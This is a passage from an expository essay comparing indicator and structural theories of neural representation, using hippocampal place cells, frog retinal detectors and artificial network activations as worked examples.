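# Structural and indicator accounts of neural representation, and whether they differ

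## What a theory of neural representation has to explain

A neural representation is an internal state of a brain or an artificial neural network that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Cognitive scientists posit such states to explain how an animal or a machine performs a task. On this view, a rat finds its way back to food partly because some of the electrical activity in its brain stands for its location. But that activity is a physical event like any other, and philosophers disagree about what could make it stand for a place.

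On the indicator account, a state represents an object because it covaries reliably with that object, as the needle of a fuel gauge covaries with the fuel in the tank. On the structural account, a set of states represents because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things they stand for, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Authors disagree about whether these are two kinds of representation. In *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics*, Facchin lists some who hold that structural representations differ from indicators and others, including himself in earlier work, who hold that they are the same.

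### A row of cells along a track

Defenders of both accounts claim place cells as an example. These are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region that matters for memory and navigation. Each place cell fires when the animal is at a specific location, called the cell's place field. *Comparing Mouse and Rat Hippocampal Place Cell Activities and Firing Sequences* describes how the cells fire in sequence as an animal runs along a path and crosses one field after another. Gothard and colleagues recorded place cells while rats ran out of a box and along a track (recordings redrawn in *Neural Dynamics Indicate Parallel Integration of Environmental and Self-Motion Information*). One cell fired immediately after the rat left the box, a second farther out, a third about halfway to the end and a fourth close to the end.

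In a larger study, *Diverse calcium dynamics underlie place field formation in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal cells*, Sumegi, Olah and colleagues (2025) trained mice to run along a virtual corridor about eight metres long. They recorded 22,325 place cells over 163 sessions with 45 mice, and the place fields covered the whole corridor.

In a simplified version of this case, each cell in a row fires at one place along the track. Does the row represent the animal's position because each cell covaries with a place, or because the order of the cells matches the order of the places?

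The second answer needs an order that belongs to the brain, and it is not obvious where to find one. Sumegi and colleagues lined the cells up themselves, sorting them by the location of each cell's largest peak of activity. The tissue has no such arrangement. Slettmoen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Place cells in CA1 lack topographical organization of firing locations*, identified 6,519 place cells in five freely moving mice and compared about 1.7 million pairs. How far apart two cells sat in the tissue had no significant relation to how far apart their place fields lay. (Many sensory areas are different: there, neighbouring cells often respond to neighbouring parts of the world.)

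In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) locates the order in how the cells activate one another. Cells whose fields lie close together tend to do so, wherever the cells themselves are in the hippocampus. Without this co-activation, he argues, the cells' sensitivity to location would not show that the rat has a map. *The content of hippocampal “replay”* sketches how running could produce this co-activation. In a simple model, one lap of a track strengthens connections in both directions between groups of cells with overlapping fields.

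### Vehicles, contents and error

Philosophers call the physical state that carries a representation's meaning its vehicle. Here the vehicle is a cell's firing, or perhaps a pattern of firing across many cells. The target is what the representation is about, here the animal's position. The content is what the vehicle conveys about the target, for example that the animal is three metres along, and it can be correct or incorrect. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, the word "vehicle" lets people discuss a candidate representation before they have decided whether it has any content.

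Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of trained networks, often conflate vehicle and content by calling both "features". The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from influential papers. In some passages a feature is a dog's snout or the colour red, and in others it is a neuron or a direction in the space of the network's possible activations. The snout is a candidate content and the neuron is a candidate vehicle, and identifying a representation's content is a different task from identifying its vehicle.

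Misrepresentation occurs when a vehicle's content is incorrect. For example, if the cell for the three-metre mark fires while the rat is at five metres, the rat may set off in the wrong direction and miss its food. Any theory of representation has to allow for misrepresentation, and simple theories tend not to. The encyclopedia gives a toy theory, which nobody has ever held, on which a state represents whatever causes it. If a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red lamp both cause the same state, then on this theory the state means something like "a red wall, or a white wall in red light". It is therefore correct on both occasions and could never be wrong.

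A theory of neural representation must also explain why, when a neuron's firing represents a place, the place does not thereby represent the firing. It must allow neural activity to represent more than its nearest causes. Many neuroscientists want to say that activity in the visual area V4 represents the colour of a passing cab, rather than only activity in another visual area, V1. The theory must also explain how some representations can be about things that do not exist, as in hallucination.

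Many theories also give a role to a consumer, the downstream part of the system that acts on a vehicle or computes with it. The consumers of a honeybee's dance are the bees that watch it and then fly to the nectar. The rings in a tree trunk covary with the tree's age, but nothing in the tree responds to their number, so they represent nothing to the tree. For the row of cells, the consumer would be whatever circuitry uses their firing to steer the animal. Shea's own theory does not require a dedicated consumer, and he doubts that a single place cell has a straightforward one when the animal is at rest, because the cell's activity has to interact with that of many other cells before it affects behaviour.

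Whether a representation's content is correct helps to explain whether the rat reaches the food or goes astray. A sceptic might still ask why we should speak of content, since a neuroscientist could in principle trace every cause from the eye to the legs without mentioning a place. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, grants this but argues that such a description leaves out how the system's internal workings connect with the world it acts in, and so how a system organised that way performs its task.

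### Why it represents at all, and why it represents this

The status question is why a state is a representation at all. A theory should explain why activity in the hippocampus is a good candidate and the colour of a neuron is not. The content question is why a state, assuming it does represent, represents one thing and not another. In the encyclopedia's example, a theory should explain why place cells stand for places and not for days of the week.

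Some alternatives for what a place cell represents are harder to rule out than the day of the week. Sumegi and colleagues held the mice's heads still under a microscope, so the mice saw the corridor only on a display, and the place fields clustered around six landmarks on its walls. A cell that fires three metres along the corridor also fires when a certain stretch of wall is in view, so anyone who says that it represents a position rather than a pattern on the wall needs to give an argument for that.

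Authors in the dispute often answer only one of the two questions. According to Facchin, one prominent version of the structural account is Gładziejewski's, which answers the status question by describing map-like vehicles inside the head. Piccinini and Wiese adopt this idea and add a separate theory of content. Cummins had proposed such maps as a theory of content in 1996. Morgan (2013) also describes an argument about status, in which proponents of structural representations say that these count as representations because they function as internal models of some distant system. William Ramsey used this argument against the view that cognition essentially involves representations, claiming that newer theories are replacing those that posited structural representations. Artiga (2026) defines a structural representation as a mechanism that uses a structural correspondence between vehicles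 and a target domain to accomplish a task, and he doubts that the notion can play the role that recent authors give it.

Shea does not separate the question of what makes something a representation from the question of what determines its content, and wants one theory to answer both. Those who separate them can consistently hold that the row of cells is a representation because the animal relies on its order, and that each cell stands for its own place because it covaries with that place. Showing that covariance determines content therefore does not refute the view that structure makes something a representation.

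### Covariance

Covariance is a matter of probability. Write Fa for "item a is in state F" and Gb for "item b is in state G". On Shea's definition, a's being in state F carries correlational information about b's being in state G exactly when

P(Gb | Fa) ≠ P(Gb)

The left side is the probability of Gb given Fa, and the right side is the probability of Gb when nothing is known about a. Suppose a mouse spends equal time in each of eight one-metre stretches of corridor. An observer who knows nothing about its brain should assign a probability of 0.125 to the mouse being in the fourth stretch. If that probability rises to 0.9 when a certain cell fires, the cell's firing covaries with the mouse being there. A fall in probability also counts, so the cell's silence carries information too, because it makes it less likely that the mouse is in that stretch.

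Covariance is an easy condition to meet, because any difference in probability is enough. Firing that makes the fourth stretch more likely also makes it more likely that a certain bit of wall is in view and that the reward is about four metres ahead. Covariance also runs in both directions. If the firing changes the probability of the place, the place changes the probability of the firing. Representation runs in only one direction, so it must involve more than covariance.

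### Structural correspondence

A structural correspondence links a set of vehicles to a set of things. Let f be a function that assigns each vehicle one of the things and leaves none of the things out. Let V be a relation among the vehicles and H a relation among the things. Following Shea, V corresponds to H under f when, for every pair of vehicles v1 and v2,

V(v1, v2) if and only if H(f(v1), f(v2))

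Three cells, a, b and c, have place fields at 1, 2 and 3 metres. The function f maps each cell to its field. V is the relation "tends to be active together with", and H is "lies no more than one metre from". Cells a and b tend to be active together, as do b and c, and each pair's places are one metre apart. Cells a and c do not tend to be active together, and their places are two metres apart. Each cell is trivially active together with itself, and each place is no distance from itself. The condition therefore holds for every pair, so co-activation among these cells corresponds to nearness among these places.

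V and H can be quite different relations. Facchin mentions sea maps that use colour to mark depth, so "darker than" on the paper corresponds to "deeper than" in the water.

In the three-cell example, each cell has its own place and each place its own cell, so the mapping is an isomorphism. If we add a cell d whose field also lies at 3 metres, and which tends to be active with b and c but not with a, the condition still holds, but two cells now share a place and the mapping is no longer one-to-one. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves relations and allows such sharing, and an isomorphism is the special case without it. Shea uses homomorphisms because they permit redundancy, which is hard to avoid when an animal has hundreds of place cells for one short corridor.

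The definition requires a function that assigns each vehicle exactly one thing, but some of the place cells that Sumegi and colleagues recorded had more than one place field. For those cells, a defender of the structural account needs a different vehicle, perhaps the pattern of activity across the whole population.

Correspondences are as easy to find as correlations. Vervet monkeys have one alarm call for eagles, one for leopards and one for snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes. Shea pairs the calls in the same order (eagle with leopard, leopard with snake, eagle with snake), and these pairs define a relation among the calls that corresponds perfectly to "higher than". The monkeys don't use this relation, because they respond to each call by its sound, without comparing it to the others. Shea and many others therefore also require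 exploitation, meaning that the system relies on the correspondence to succeed at a task.

### Units, activation vectors and tuning curves

The same dispute arises over artificial neural networks, which consist of units. A typical unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation, which roughly corresponds to a neuron's firing rate. An activation vector lists the activations of many units for one input. For 500 units, it is a list of 500 numbers, or equivalently a point in a 500-dimensional space. *Learning place cell representations and context-dependent remapping* describes its trained networks with such vectors, in which each component is one unit's firing rate at a given location.

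A tuning curve describes how a single cell or unit responds across many inputs by plotting its average activity against some property of the world, such as the animal's position. A table with invented numbers shows how tuning curves relate to activation vectors.

| | Animal at 1 m | Animal at 2 m | Animal at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell a | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cell b | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Cell c | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

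Each row is a tuning curve that peaks in the cell's place field. Each column is an activation vector, and columns for neighbouring places are more alike than columns for distant ones.

### What a researcher has to find

Suppose a researcher trains a network to navigate and wants to say that it represents position. On the indicator account, she needs units, or directions in activation space, that covary with position, and evidence that the network relies on them because they do. She can disturb one unit and check whether the network makes the steering errors that a wrong position estimate would cause.

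On the structural account, she also has to show that relations among the vehicles mirror relations among positions, and that later stages of the computation depend on those relations. This test is harder to design, because she has to change how the vehicles relate to one another while leaving each one's link to its own position intact. If the network then navigates exactly as before, it was not using the relations among the vehicles, even though they mirrored those among positions.

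## The indicator account: content comes from reliable covariance

Some cells in a frog's retina fire when a small dark object moves across the frog's field of view. At a pond the object is often a fly, and the frog snaps at it. Defenders of the indicator account treat this as one of the simplest cases of neural representation. They say the firing represents a fly because it covaries with flies and the frog relies on it for that reason. The account requires this reliance because covariance alone is too common to make anything a representation. The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the best-known version in two books, published in 1981 and 1988.

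### Indication

Dretske wanted to explain minds by means of something that exists without them. He chose information, which he understood as the lawful dependence of one condition on another. In his own summary of the 1981 book, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines it in terms of probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F exactly when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

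Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is some fuel left only if its reading makes this certain. In 1988 Dretske called this relation indication.

The dependence has to be more than a coincidence. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in, because it would not read 72°F if the room were at another temperature. It carries no information about the room next door, even if both rooms are at 72°F.

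One of Dretske's three reasons for insisting on a probability of 1 is that a signal could otherwise carry two pieces of information without carrying their conjunction. Suppose 0.9 were enough, and a signal made it 0.91 probable that an object is small and 0.91 probable that it is dark. The signal would then carry both pieces of information. But if size and colour are independent, the probability that the object is both small and dark is only about 0.83, which is below the threshold.

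With a threshold of 0.9, information could also disappear along a chain. Activity deep in the brain might make it 0.91 probable that a retinal cell has fired, and the retinal firing might make it 0.91 probable that a fly is present, while the brain activity makes the fly's presence less than 0.9 probable. Dretske thinks a copy of a copy should carry whatever information the original carried, which he calls the xerox principle.

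Dretske's remaining reason concerns knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, and he sees no reason to say that she has that information.

Dretske argues that a gauge reading can make a fact certain even though the gauge's spring could break, because we work out the probability of that fact while holding some conditions fixed, including the state of the spring. He calls these channel conditions, and he admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic.

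### Recruitment and error

Indication defined this way leaves no more room for error than the toy theory that a state represents whatever causes it. Rupert explains in *Representation and Mental Representation* that a state indicates the smallest set of conditions such that at least one of them must hold whenever the state is active. If a pellet flicked past the frog also activates the cell, the cell indicates "a fly or a pellet" rather than a fly.

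In 1981 Dretske argued that learning makes error possible. A child who learns to recognise birds while someone corrects her mistakes develops an internal structure that responds to the information that something is a bird. Later she sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The aeroplane has activated a structure whose role is to carry information about birds, so she has a false belief. Dretske compares this to a patch of blue ink on a map, which means water even if the mapmaker put it there by mistake.

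Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) describes how an internal state acquires the function of indicating a condition. The state already indicates the condition, and the animal makes a certain movement while the state is active. When the condition holds, the movement brings a reward, which strengthens the connection between the state and the movement until the state controls the movement. Dretske calls this process recruitment, and it gives the state its function. A state with a function can fail to perform it, as a heart can fail to pump.

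Rupert illustrates this with a state that both cows and horses activate. If cows but not horses provided the reward during learning, the state acquires the function of indicating cows. When a horse later activates it, the state misrepresents the horse as a cow.

Recruitment is also supposed to show how content can matter to behaviour. When an opera singer's high note breaks a glass, the sound breaks it, regardless of what the words mean. Dretske accepts that the immediate cause of an animal's movement is likewise physical, but he argues that content explains why a brain state is connected to that movement rather than another. He calls content a structuring cause of the movement, and calls whatever sets off the movement on a particular occasion its triggering cause.

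The frog's cell was recruited mostly by natural selection, because frogs that snapped when it fired ate more and left more offspring. Dretske accepts that selection can give a state the function of indicating something, but he thinks that what a state indicates explains the animal's behaviour only if learning recruited the state. Shea thinks this restriction is a mistake. If the cell had not covaried with food, selection would not have preserved its connection to the tongue, so the correlation helps explain why frogs snap as they do.

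Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though in ways that point to a better theory. The frog illustrates one difficulty. If pellets could always set off the cell, then it never indicated flies in Dretske's strict sense, and it would have to acquire the function of indicating flies without ever having done so.

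### A cell that is wrong half the time

Many later authors have dropped the demand for certainty. In his 1983 commentary *Probability and information*, Suppes called this demand a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's plan. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, argues that it rules out most of the signals that animals use. Holding channel conditions fixed helps only a little. Dretske can treat a doorbell's wiring as fixed, but he can't do the same with the absence of children who ring it and run away, because such children often ring doorbells. In 1988 Dretske stopped requiring that a law underlie the correlation and asked only that something explain its persistence, but he still required the correlation to be perfect.

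A numerical example shows what we lose by requiring this. Suppose flies are present 10% of the time, and the cell fires in 90% of those cases and in 10% of the others. In 1,000 moments at the pond, we should expect the following.

| | Fly present | No fly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell fires | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Cell silent | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The probability of a fly given firing is

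P(fly | firing) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

Half of the firings are false alarms, because moments without a fly are much more common than moments with one. By Dretske's definition, the firing therefore does not carry the information that a fly is present. It still raises the probability of a fly from 0.1 to 0.5. When the cell is silent, the probability falls from 0.1 to about 0.01.

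Scarantino distinguishes between a signal raising a hypothesis's probability and leaving the hypothesis highly probable. Dretske's definition requires both, with a final probability of 1. Scarantino's own definition, like Shea's, requires only a change in probability, though Scarantino measures the change relative to background data.

Claude Shannon's theory of communication provides a way to measure the change. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Without the cell, the uncertainty about whether a fly is present is 0.47 bits. It is lower than for a coin because "no fly" is usually a safe guess. Once we know whether the cell is firing, the average uncertainty is 0.26 bits. The difference, 0.21 bits, is the mutual information between cell and fly:

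I = Σ P(s, r) log₂ [P(s | r) / P(s)]

The sum runs over the four combinations of fly or no fly (s) with firing or silence (r). The result is an average, and Dretske had complained that we cannot tell from an average what a particular signal is about. Scarantino therefore uses the logarithm inside the sum to measure the information an individual signal carries. For firing and a fly, this value is log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 2.3 bits.

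A cell this unreliable can still be very useful. Suppose that a fly provides 10 units of energy, that each snap uses 1, and that the frog never misses a fly that is there. The frog gains 4 units per snap on average if it snaps whenever the cell fires, but nothing if it snaps at random moments. With predators, an even weaker correlation may be enough. Shea notes that a state which signals only a small chance of a predator can be a plausible candidate for representing one.

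Dretske's arguments for requiring certainty identify a problem with requiring only that a signal raise a probability. Probability raising is not transitive. One event can make a second more likely, and the second can make a third more likely, without the first making the third more likely. The xerox principle therefore fails for the weaker notion. This matters for a theory of knowledge, which was a large part of Dretske's subject in 1981, but it matters less for the frog, which can rely on signals that are probably right.

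But the weaker notion does not explain error by itself. If a firing raises the probability of a fly to 0.5, it does so whether or not there is a fly. To call the firing incorrect when there is no fly, we still need a function that it failed to perform.

### Choosing among the correlations

If a signal can carry information about something just by changing its probability, without making it certain, then the frog's cell carries information about small moving objects, shadows on the retina and warm weather as well as about flies. Shea narrows this to correlations an organism could exploit. For a correlation to count as what he calls exploitable correlational information, one state must always raise the probability of the other, or always lower it, within some region and for a single underlying reason. A region may be a stretch of space and time or a collection of things, so the correlation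 may hold in only one pond.

Requiring that the correlation hold for a single reason excludes luck. In Shea's example, a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria. Someone who has fallen ill from such meat then avoids leaves of the same shade, which in leaves happens by chance to be a sign of a plant toxin. She avoids poisoning, but the correlation she learned about does not explain why. The definition also covers whole ranges of states. A person who has worked out from a few trees that the number of rings matches the tree's age in years can correctly date a tree with forty-two rings, even if she has never seen that number, because the same growth process produces all the rings.

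Many exploitable correlations remain. On Shea's theory, the content is given by whichever correlation figures in the best causal explanation of how the system came to perform its task successfully across a range of circumstances. For the frog, the correlation with small dark things explains feeding only if we add that small dark things at ponds tend to be food. The correlation with flying food needs no such addition, so the cell represents flying food.

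Karen Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) defends a causal version of the account that leads to a different answer. On her view, a sensory state represents C when the sensory system has the function of producing that state in response to C. A fly's size, darkness and motion affect the frog's retina, but its nutritional value does not. The frog's visual system therefore has the function of responding to something small, dark and moving, and that is what the cell represents. Because causation runs in one direction, this version also explains why a fly does not represent the cell's firing.

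The cell's response to a pellet is an error on Shea's view and a correct representation on Neander's. This is a form of the disjunction problem, the problem of ruling out contents such as "a fly or a moving black dot", and Shea reports a common feeling that informational theories have no adequate answer to it. Shea and Neander both accept that covariance is the source of content in this case, so their disagreement does not count against that claim. They disagree about which covariance matters and whether causation must underlie it, which shows that recordings of the cell would not settle its content.

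Rupert questions whether success should have this role. In his review of Shea's book, he argues that cognitive scientists often explain behaviour that is neither a success nor a failure. For example, a person who has seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it is more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. Shea replies that, in many central cases, task functions determine which outputs count as the successes to be explained. The "lamp" example does not refute this claim about many cases, but the claim leaves open what gives content to the states behind such behaviour.

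### Recording from cells

The account's best support may be how well it fits the practice of neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) that fire for an edge at a particular orientation in a particular part of the visual field. According to Shea, this discovery helped motivate theories that base content on information. Researchers still present stimuli, record from a cell, find out what makes it fire, and describe it as an edge detector or a place cell. If content comes from covariance, this procedure should reveal what cells represent.

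Such an experiment usually measures how probable firing is given a stimulus, but Dretske and Shea define information by how probable the state of the world is given the firing, which also depends on how common that state is. Suppose we take the frog to a laboratory and show it flies half the time. The cell responds as before, but the probability of a fly when it fires is now 0.9 instead of 0.5. Firing multiplies the odds of a fly by nine in both places. For Shea, the correlation that matters is the one in the environment where the animal acquired or uses the behaviour, so the experimenter also needs to know how common flies are there.

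Neuroscientists also tend to treat a stronger correlation as a better guide to what a cell represents. Shea considers it implausible that a state always represents whatever it correlates with most strongly. A state that correlates roughly with predators may correlate much more closely with a pattern of shadow on the retina. A recording also cannot show that the rest of the brain uses a correlation. The relative timing of two neurons' firing might carry much information about a stimulus, but if no other neuron is sensitive to that timing, the animal cannot use the information. Researchers who train probes to read properties from artificial networks face the same difficulty.

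### Ramsey's objection that detectors are relays

William Ramsey thinks this practice rests on too loose a notion of representation. He holds that a state has to function as a representation to be one, and Ward (2026) agrees. In *The receptor notion and its problems*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey holds that the representations in classical computational theories of the mind meet this requirement, and contrasts them with detectors, which he calls receptors.

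Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, describes the receptor notion that Ramsey attacks, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Ramsey thinks scientists rely on this notion when they ascribe representations to edge-detecting cells in V1, to the frog's fly detectors and to the Venus flytrap. But pulling the trigger of a gun regularly and reliably moves the firing pin, so the firing pin would represent the state of the trigger. Smoke would also represent fire, and rusting iron water and oxygen. Ramsey finds this absurd and concludes that receptors are only relays, which pass a cause along from stimulus to response. Carrying information does not make them more than relays because, as *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* points out, every link in such a chain typically carries information.

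Dretske's theory doesn't count smoke and rust as representations, because nothing recruited either of them to indicate anything. The firing pin is a harder case. A gunmaker installed it to move when the trigger does, so it has a function that depends on a correlation, and it can malfunction. For this kind of reason, Ramsey extends his objection to states with acquired functions.

Rupert replies that the argument would eliminate far too much. Electrostatic forces help drive DNA transcription and also act everywhere else, but nobody concludes that molecular biologists should give up the notion of a nucleic acid. The comparison shows that a representation can be made of common materials. But as Rupert recognises, it does not address Ramsey's main complaint, that a detector's covariance plays the same role in a brain as in a gun.

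His answer to that complaint is more persuasive. An edge-detecting cell in V1 can contribute to many different responses. It helps someone see a table, and that person can then put a cup on it or push it against the door to keep out intruders. Some of the visual system's detectors are also active in imagination, when no edge is in view. Unlike a firing pin, the cell contributes to all this by tracking edges, within a larger system that learns and corrects its errors.

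This defence works better for V1 than for the frog's fly detector. Rupert counts a state as a mental representation only if it helps to explain intelligent behaviour through processing distinctive of cognition. If the detector simply triggers a snap, he may have to concede to Ramsey that it is not a mental representation.

Marc Artiga has defended a more liberal view of what counts as a representation. His *Understanding Structural Representations* describes liberals as willing to count even the firing of photoreceptors and retinal ganglion cells. One of his examples of a detector is a cell in a cricket's ear that responds to the ultrasound of hunting bats. A liberal can point out that the cricket escapes because the firing covaries with bats, and that when a loudspeaker sets off the cell, the cricket flees although no bat is there. The content of the firing explains both the success and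 the mistake. The cell also relays a cause, but so does any physical state that affects behaviour, including the states that Ramsey accepts as representations.

Akagi rejects a different premise of the argument. He finds the smoke and firing pin examples compelling, but doubts that the receptor notion is a charitable account of what cognitive scientists do. If he is right, Ramsey has refuted a definition but has not undermined the scientists' practice.

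Ramsey's objection succeeds against the bare receptor notion, which is a good reason to require a function as well as a reliable cause. Whether a function is enough depends on whether we count the firing pin as a representation. Shea's theory gives a principled reason not to, because it requires a system to achieve its outcome from a range of inputs and in varied conditions. A firing pin turns one kind of push into one kind of strike, while a frog can catch flies in many positions. But the frog needs many cells that respond to different parts of its visual field to do this, and a single cell's covariance with flies cannot explain how the frog aims.

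## The structural account: content comes from shared relations

On the indicator account, each state gets its content from its own link to the world, so a researcher could in principle work out what one cell represents without looking at any other. Defenders of the structural account hold that a state stands for a particular thing because of its place in a whole set of states, much as a dot on a map stands for a town partly because of its distance and direction from the other dots. Their best argument is that a map can do something a collection of indicators cannot.

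### A distance that nobody measured

A surveyor walks 300 metres due east from a gate to a well. She goes back to the gate and walks 400 metres due north to an oak. A marsh lies between the well and the oak, so she never walks from one to the other. On her map, one centimetre stands for 100 metres. She draws the well 3 centimetres to the right of the gate and the oak 4 centimetres above it. Then she lays a ruler between the well and the oak, and it reads 5 centimetres:

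√(3² + 4²) = 5

The oak is therefore 500 metres from the well.

Suppose she had instead put a detector at each place, and each detector lit a lamp in her office whenever someone was there. Each lamp would covary reliably with visitors to one place. She would have only a list pairing the first lamp with the gate, the second with the well and the third with the oak. The list would not include distances, and the spacing of the lamps on her wall would not represent anything. Even if the detectors never made a mistake, she would still not know how far the oak is from the well.

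A critic might point out that a clerk could also calculate the third distance from a longer list, one that included the two distances and directions the surveyor measured. The clerk would be doing with numbers what the surveyor did with a ruler. The relations among his numbers mirror the relations among the places, and he relies on this to learn something new. The missing distance has to come from relations among vehicles, but those vehicles need not form a picture.

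The benefit grows with the number of places. Ten places have 45 distances between them. If the surveyor walks from the gate to each of the other nine and notes each distance and direction, she can read the remaining 36 distances off her map.

In 1991 the philosopher Chris Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning, or reasoning about a stand-in to draw conclusions about the thing it stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* gives the example of a doctor who learns about a patient's bones from an X-ray. Swoyer explained that such reasoning works because the stand-in and its target share a structure, so a conclusion about relations in the first carries over to relations in the second. He thought many other things worked this way, including several kinds of mental representation.

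However, the surveyor understands her map, and a brain contains no such reader. A structural account of neural representation has to explain how relations among vehicles can give them content when nobody interprets them.

### From resemblance to shared relations

In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman answered an old objection to explaining thought by resemblance, that brain states do not look like the things we think about. They proposed that the relations among internal states resemble the relations among the things represented, which they called second-order isomorphism. The internal state for a square should be more closely related to the state for a rectangle than to the state for a flash of light, but it need not be square. *Similarity to reference shapes as a basis for shape representation*, which credits the notion to Shepard's work of 1968, describes it as a correspondence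 between the similarities among shapes in the world and the similarities among their internal representations.

Shepard and Chipman asked people to judge how alike American states are in shape, sometimes showing them the outlines and sometimes only the names. The two sets of judgements agreed closely, which suggests that whatever people retrieved from memory preserved the similarities among the shapes. The judgements could not show which physical relations among brain states were responsible. The vehicles in this proposal are alternative internal states, one when a person thinks of Texas and another when they think of Ohio, and the resemblance concerns the relations among all these possible internal states.

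The philosopher Robert Cummins applied the idea to processes in his 1989 book *Meaning and Mental Representation*. He considered computers whose internal states follow one another by rule. Write i for an input, s for the machine's current state and o for the state that results:

o = f(i, s)

Facchin illustrates this with a program that keeps track of a shop's stock. If s stands for 40 shirts in stock and i for 3 shirts sold, then f is subtraction and the machine moves to the state that stands for 37. The machine simulates the shop because its states follow one another in a pattern that matches the changes in the stock, even though its electronic steps don't resemble customers carrying shirts out of the door. The machine itself does the surrogative reasoning, because it moves to the new state without anyone reading the old one.

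In 1996 Cummins proposed a theory of content based on maps and described a car that steers itself through an S-shaped track. The car has a groove inside it with the same shape as the track. A rudder moves along the groove as the car moves forward, and each turn of the rudder turns the front wheels. The car gets through without touching a wall because the groove curves where the track curves. The car depends on the groove's shape much as a driver depends on a map, although nobody reads the groove.

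In *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation* (2004), Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie made the required resemblance more precise and less strict. They required a one-to-one structural correspondence, but only between some of the vehicles and some of the objects, and only for some of their relations. The rest need not match, so an internal map can leave out most of what is there. The relations among the vehicles must also be physical. According to Facchin, O'Brien and Opie mainly wanted an account in which content could have effects, and physical relations inside a system can influence what the system does next.

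Paul Churchland used a similar idea to explain the contents of trained networks, most fully in his 2012 book *Plato's Camera*. On his view, often called state-space semantics, the space of a network's possible activation vectors works as a map of whatever the network has learned to classify. An activation vector represents dogs because of its distances from the vectors for other things. For example, two units in a network might have these activations (the numbers are invented):

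| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Trout | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The distance between the vectors for wolf and dog is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. The vector for trout is about 0.99 from the one for wolf and 0.85 from the one for dog. A second network could have the two columns swapped, so that unit 1 responds strongly to trout instead of wolves. Every distance would be the same, so on Churchland's view the contents would be too. If we instead assigned content to each unit according to what it responds to, we would describe the two networks differently.

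In 2007, Ramsey required that a representation function as a representation, and he named this requirement the job description challenge. The car's groove meets the challenge because it guides the car as a map would. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* (Lee and Calder, 2023) explains that, in Ramsey's view, classical computational theories meet it because they posit internal models of the world, whereas theories based on neural networks do not.

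Churchland's view seems to conflict with Ramsey's verdict on networks, but Facchin thinks the two had different notions of structural representation. Ramsey was considering simple networks that assign labels to inputs. Such a network does not simulate anything, because it goes straight from a picture to the word "dog" without passing through states that match a process in the world. But the arrangement of its activation vectors can still match the similarities among animals. Facchin therefore thinks Ramsey was right that these classifiers contain no simulations, but wrong to conclude the same about all neural networks, since some do simulate processes.

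### Four features of a map

A key opens a lock because their shapes match, but few people would say that the key represents the lock. Examples like this persuaded Paweł Gładziejewski that a useful resemblance is not enough to meet Ramsey's challenge. His *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (2015) sets out four features that together make part of a mechanism a representation.

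The part must resemble its target in structure, as the car's groove resembles the track, and it must guide action through this resemblance. In the car, the consumer is the steering wheel, which has no direct contact with the track. It turns correctly only if the groove has the right shape, so recutting the groove to a different shape would make the car crash.

The third feature is decoupling, meaning that a representation can function when its target is not acting on it. Gładziejewski distinguishes a weak form from a strong one. The groove is weakly decoupled because the track affects neither the groove nor the steering wheel, although the car as a whole is on the track. To illustrate the strong form, he imagines a car that carries a miniature of itself and several miniature tracks and grooves. Before setting off, the car runs the miniature along a small track with one groove after another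 and picks the groove that works. It thus uses a representation to plan a drive on a track it has not yet reached.

The last feature is that the system can detect its own errors. Suppose the car enters an S-shaped track, but its groove has a different shape. The groove would have guided the car through a track that matched it, and Gładziejewski suggests that this is the track it represents. It therefore misrepresents the track the car is on. The car cannot compare its groove with the track from outside, just as an animal cannot compare its internal map with the world that way. Following the psychologist Mark Bickhard, Gładziejewski argues that a system can discover the error when its action fails. The car could do this if it had a bumper that registered collisions and a mechanism that replaced the groove after too many of them.

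Gładziejewski thinks that anything with all four features is similar enough to familiar representations, such as maps, to count as one, but he does not claim that every representation has all four. Lee and Calder go further and treat the four as necessary for structural representation, while allowing that a system might represent in some other way. They also combine error detection with error correction, because it is hard to imagine how a researcher could observe a system detecting an error unless the system then changed something.

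Neither Lee and Calder nor Gładziejewski requires a perfect likeness. *Structural representations* (Gładziejewski and Miłkowski 2017) points out that too close a likeness can be harmful, because a very detailed internal map takes time and resources to use, and one that fits past experience in every detail may predict new situations badly.

Only the first two features concern structure. A system could detect its errors, or use a state when its target is absent, whether or not the state resembled anything. Artiga worries that conditions of this kind may explain what the philosophers who add them credit to structure. The worry seems justified for decoupling and error detection. They explain why a map is more like a representation than a key is, but they don't show that shared structure makes the difference. The worry applies less to Shea's requirement, because it concerns how the system uses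 the structure.

### A part that responds to the relation

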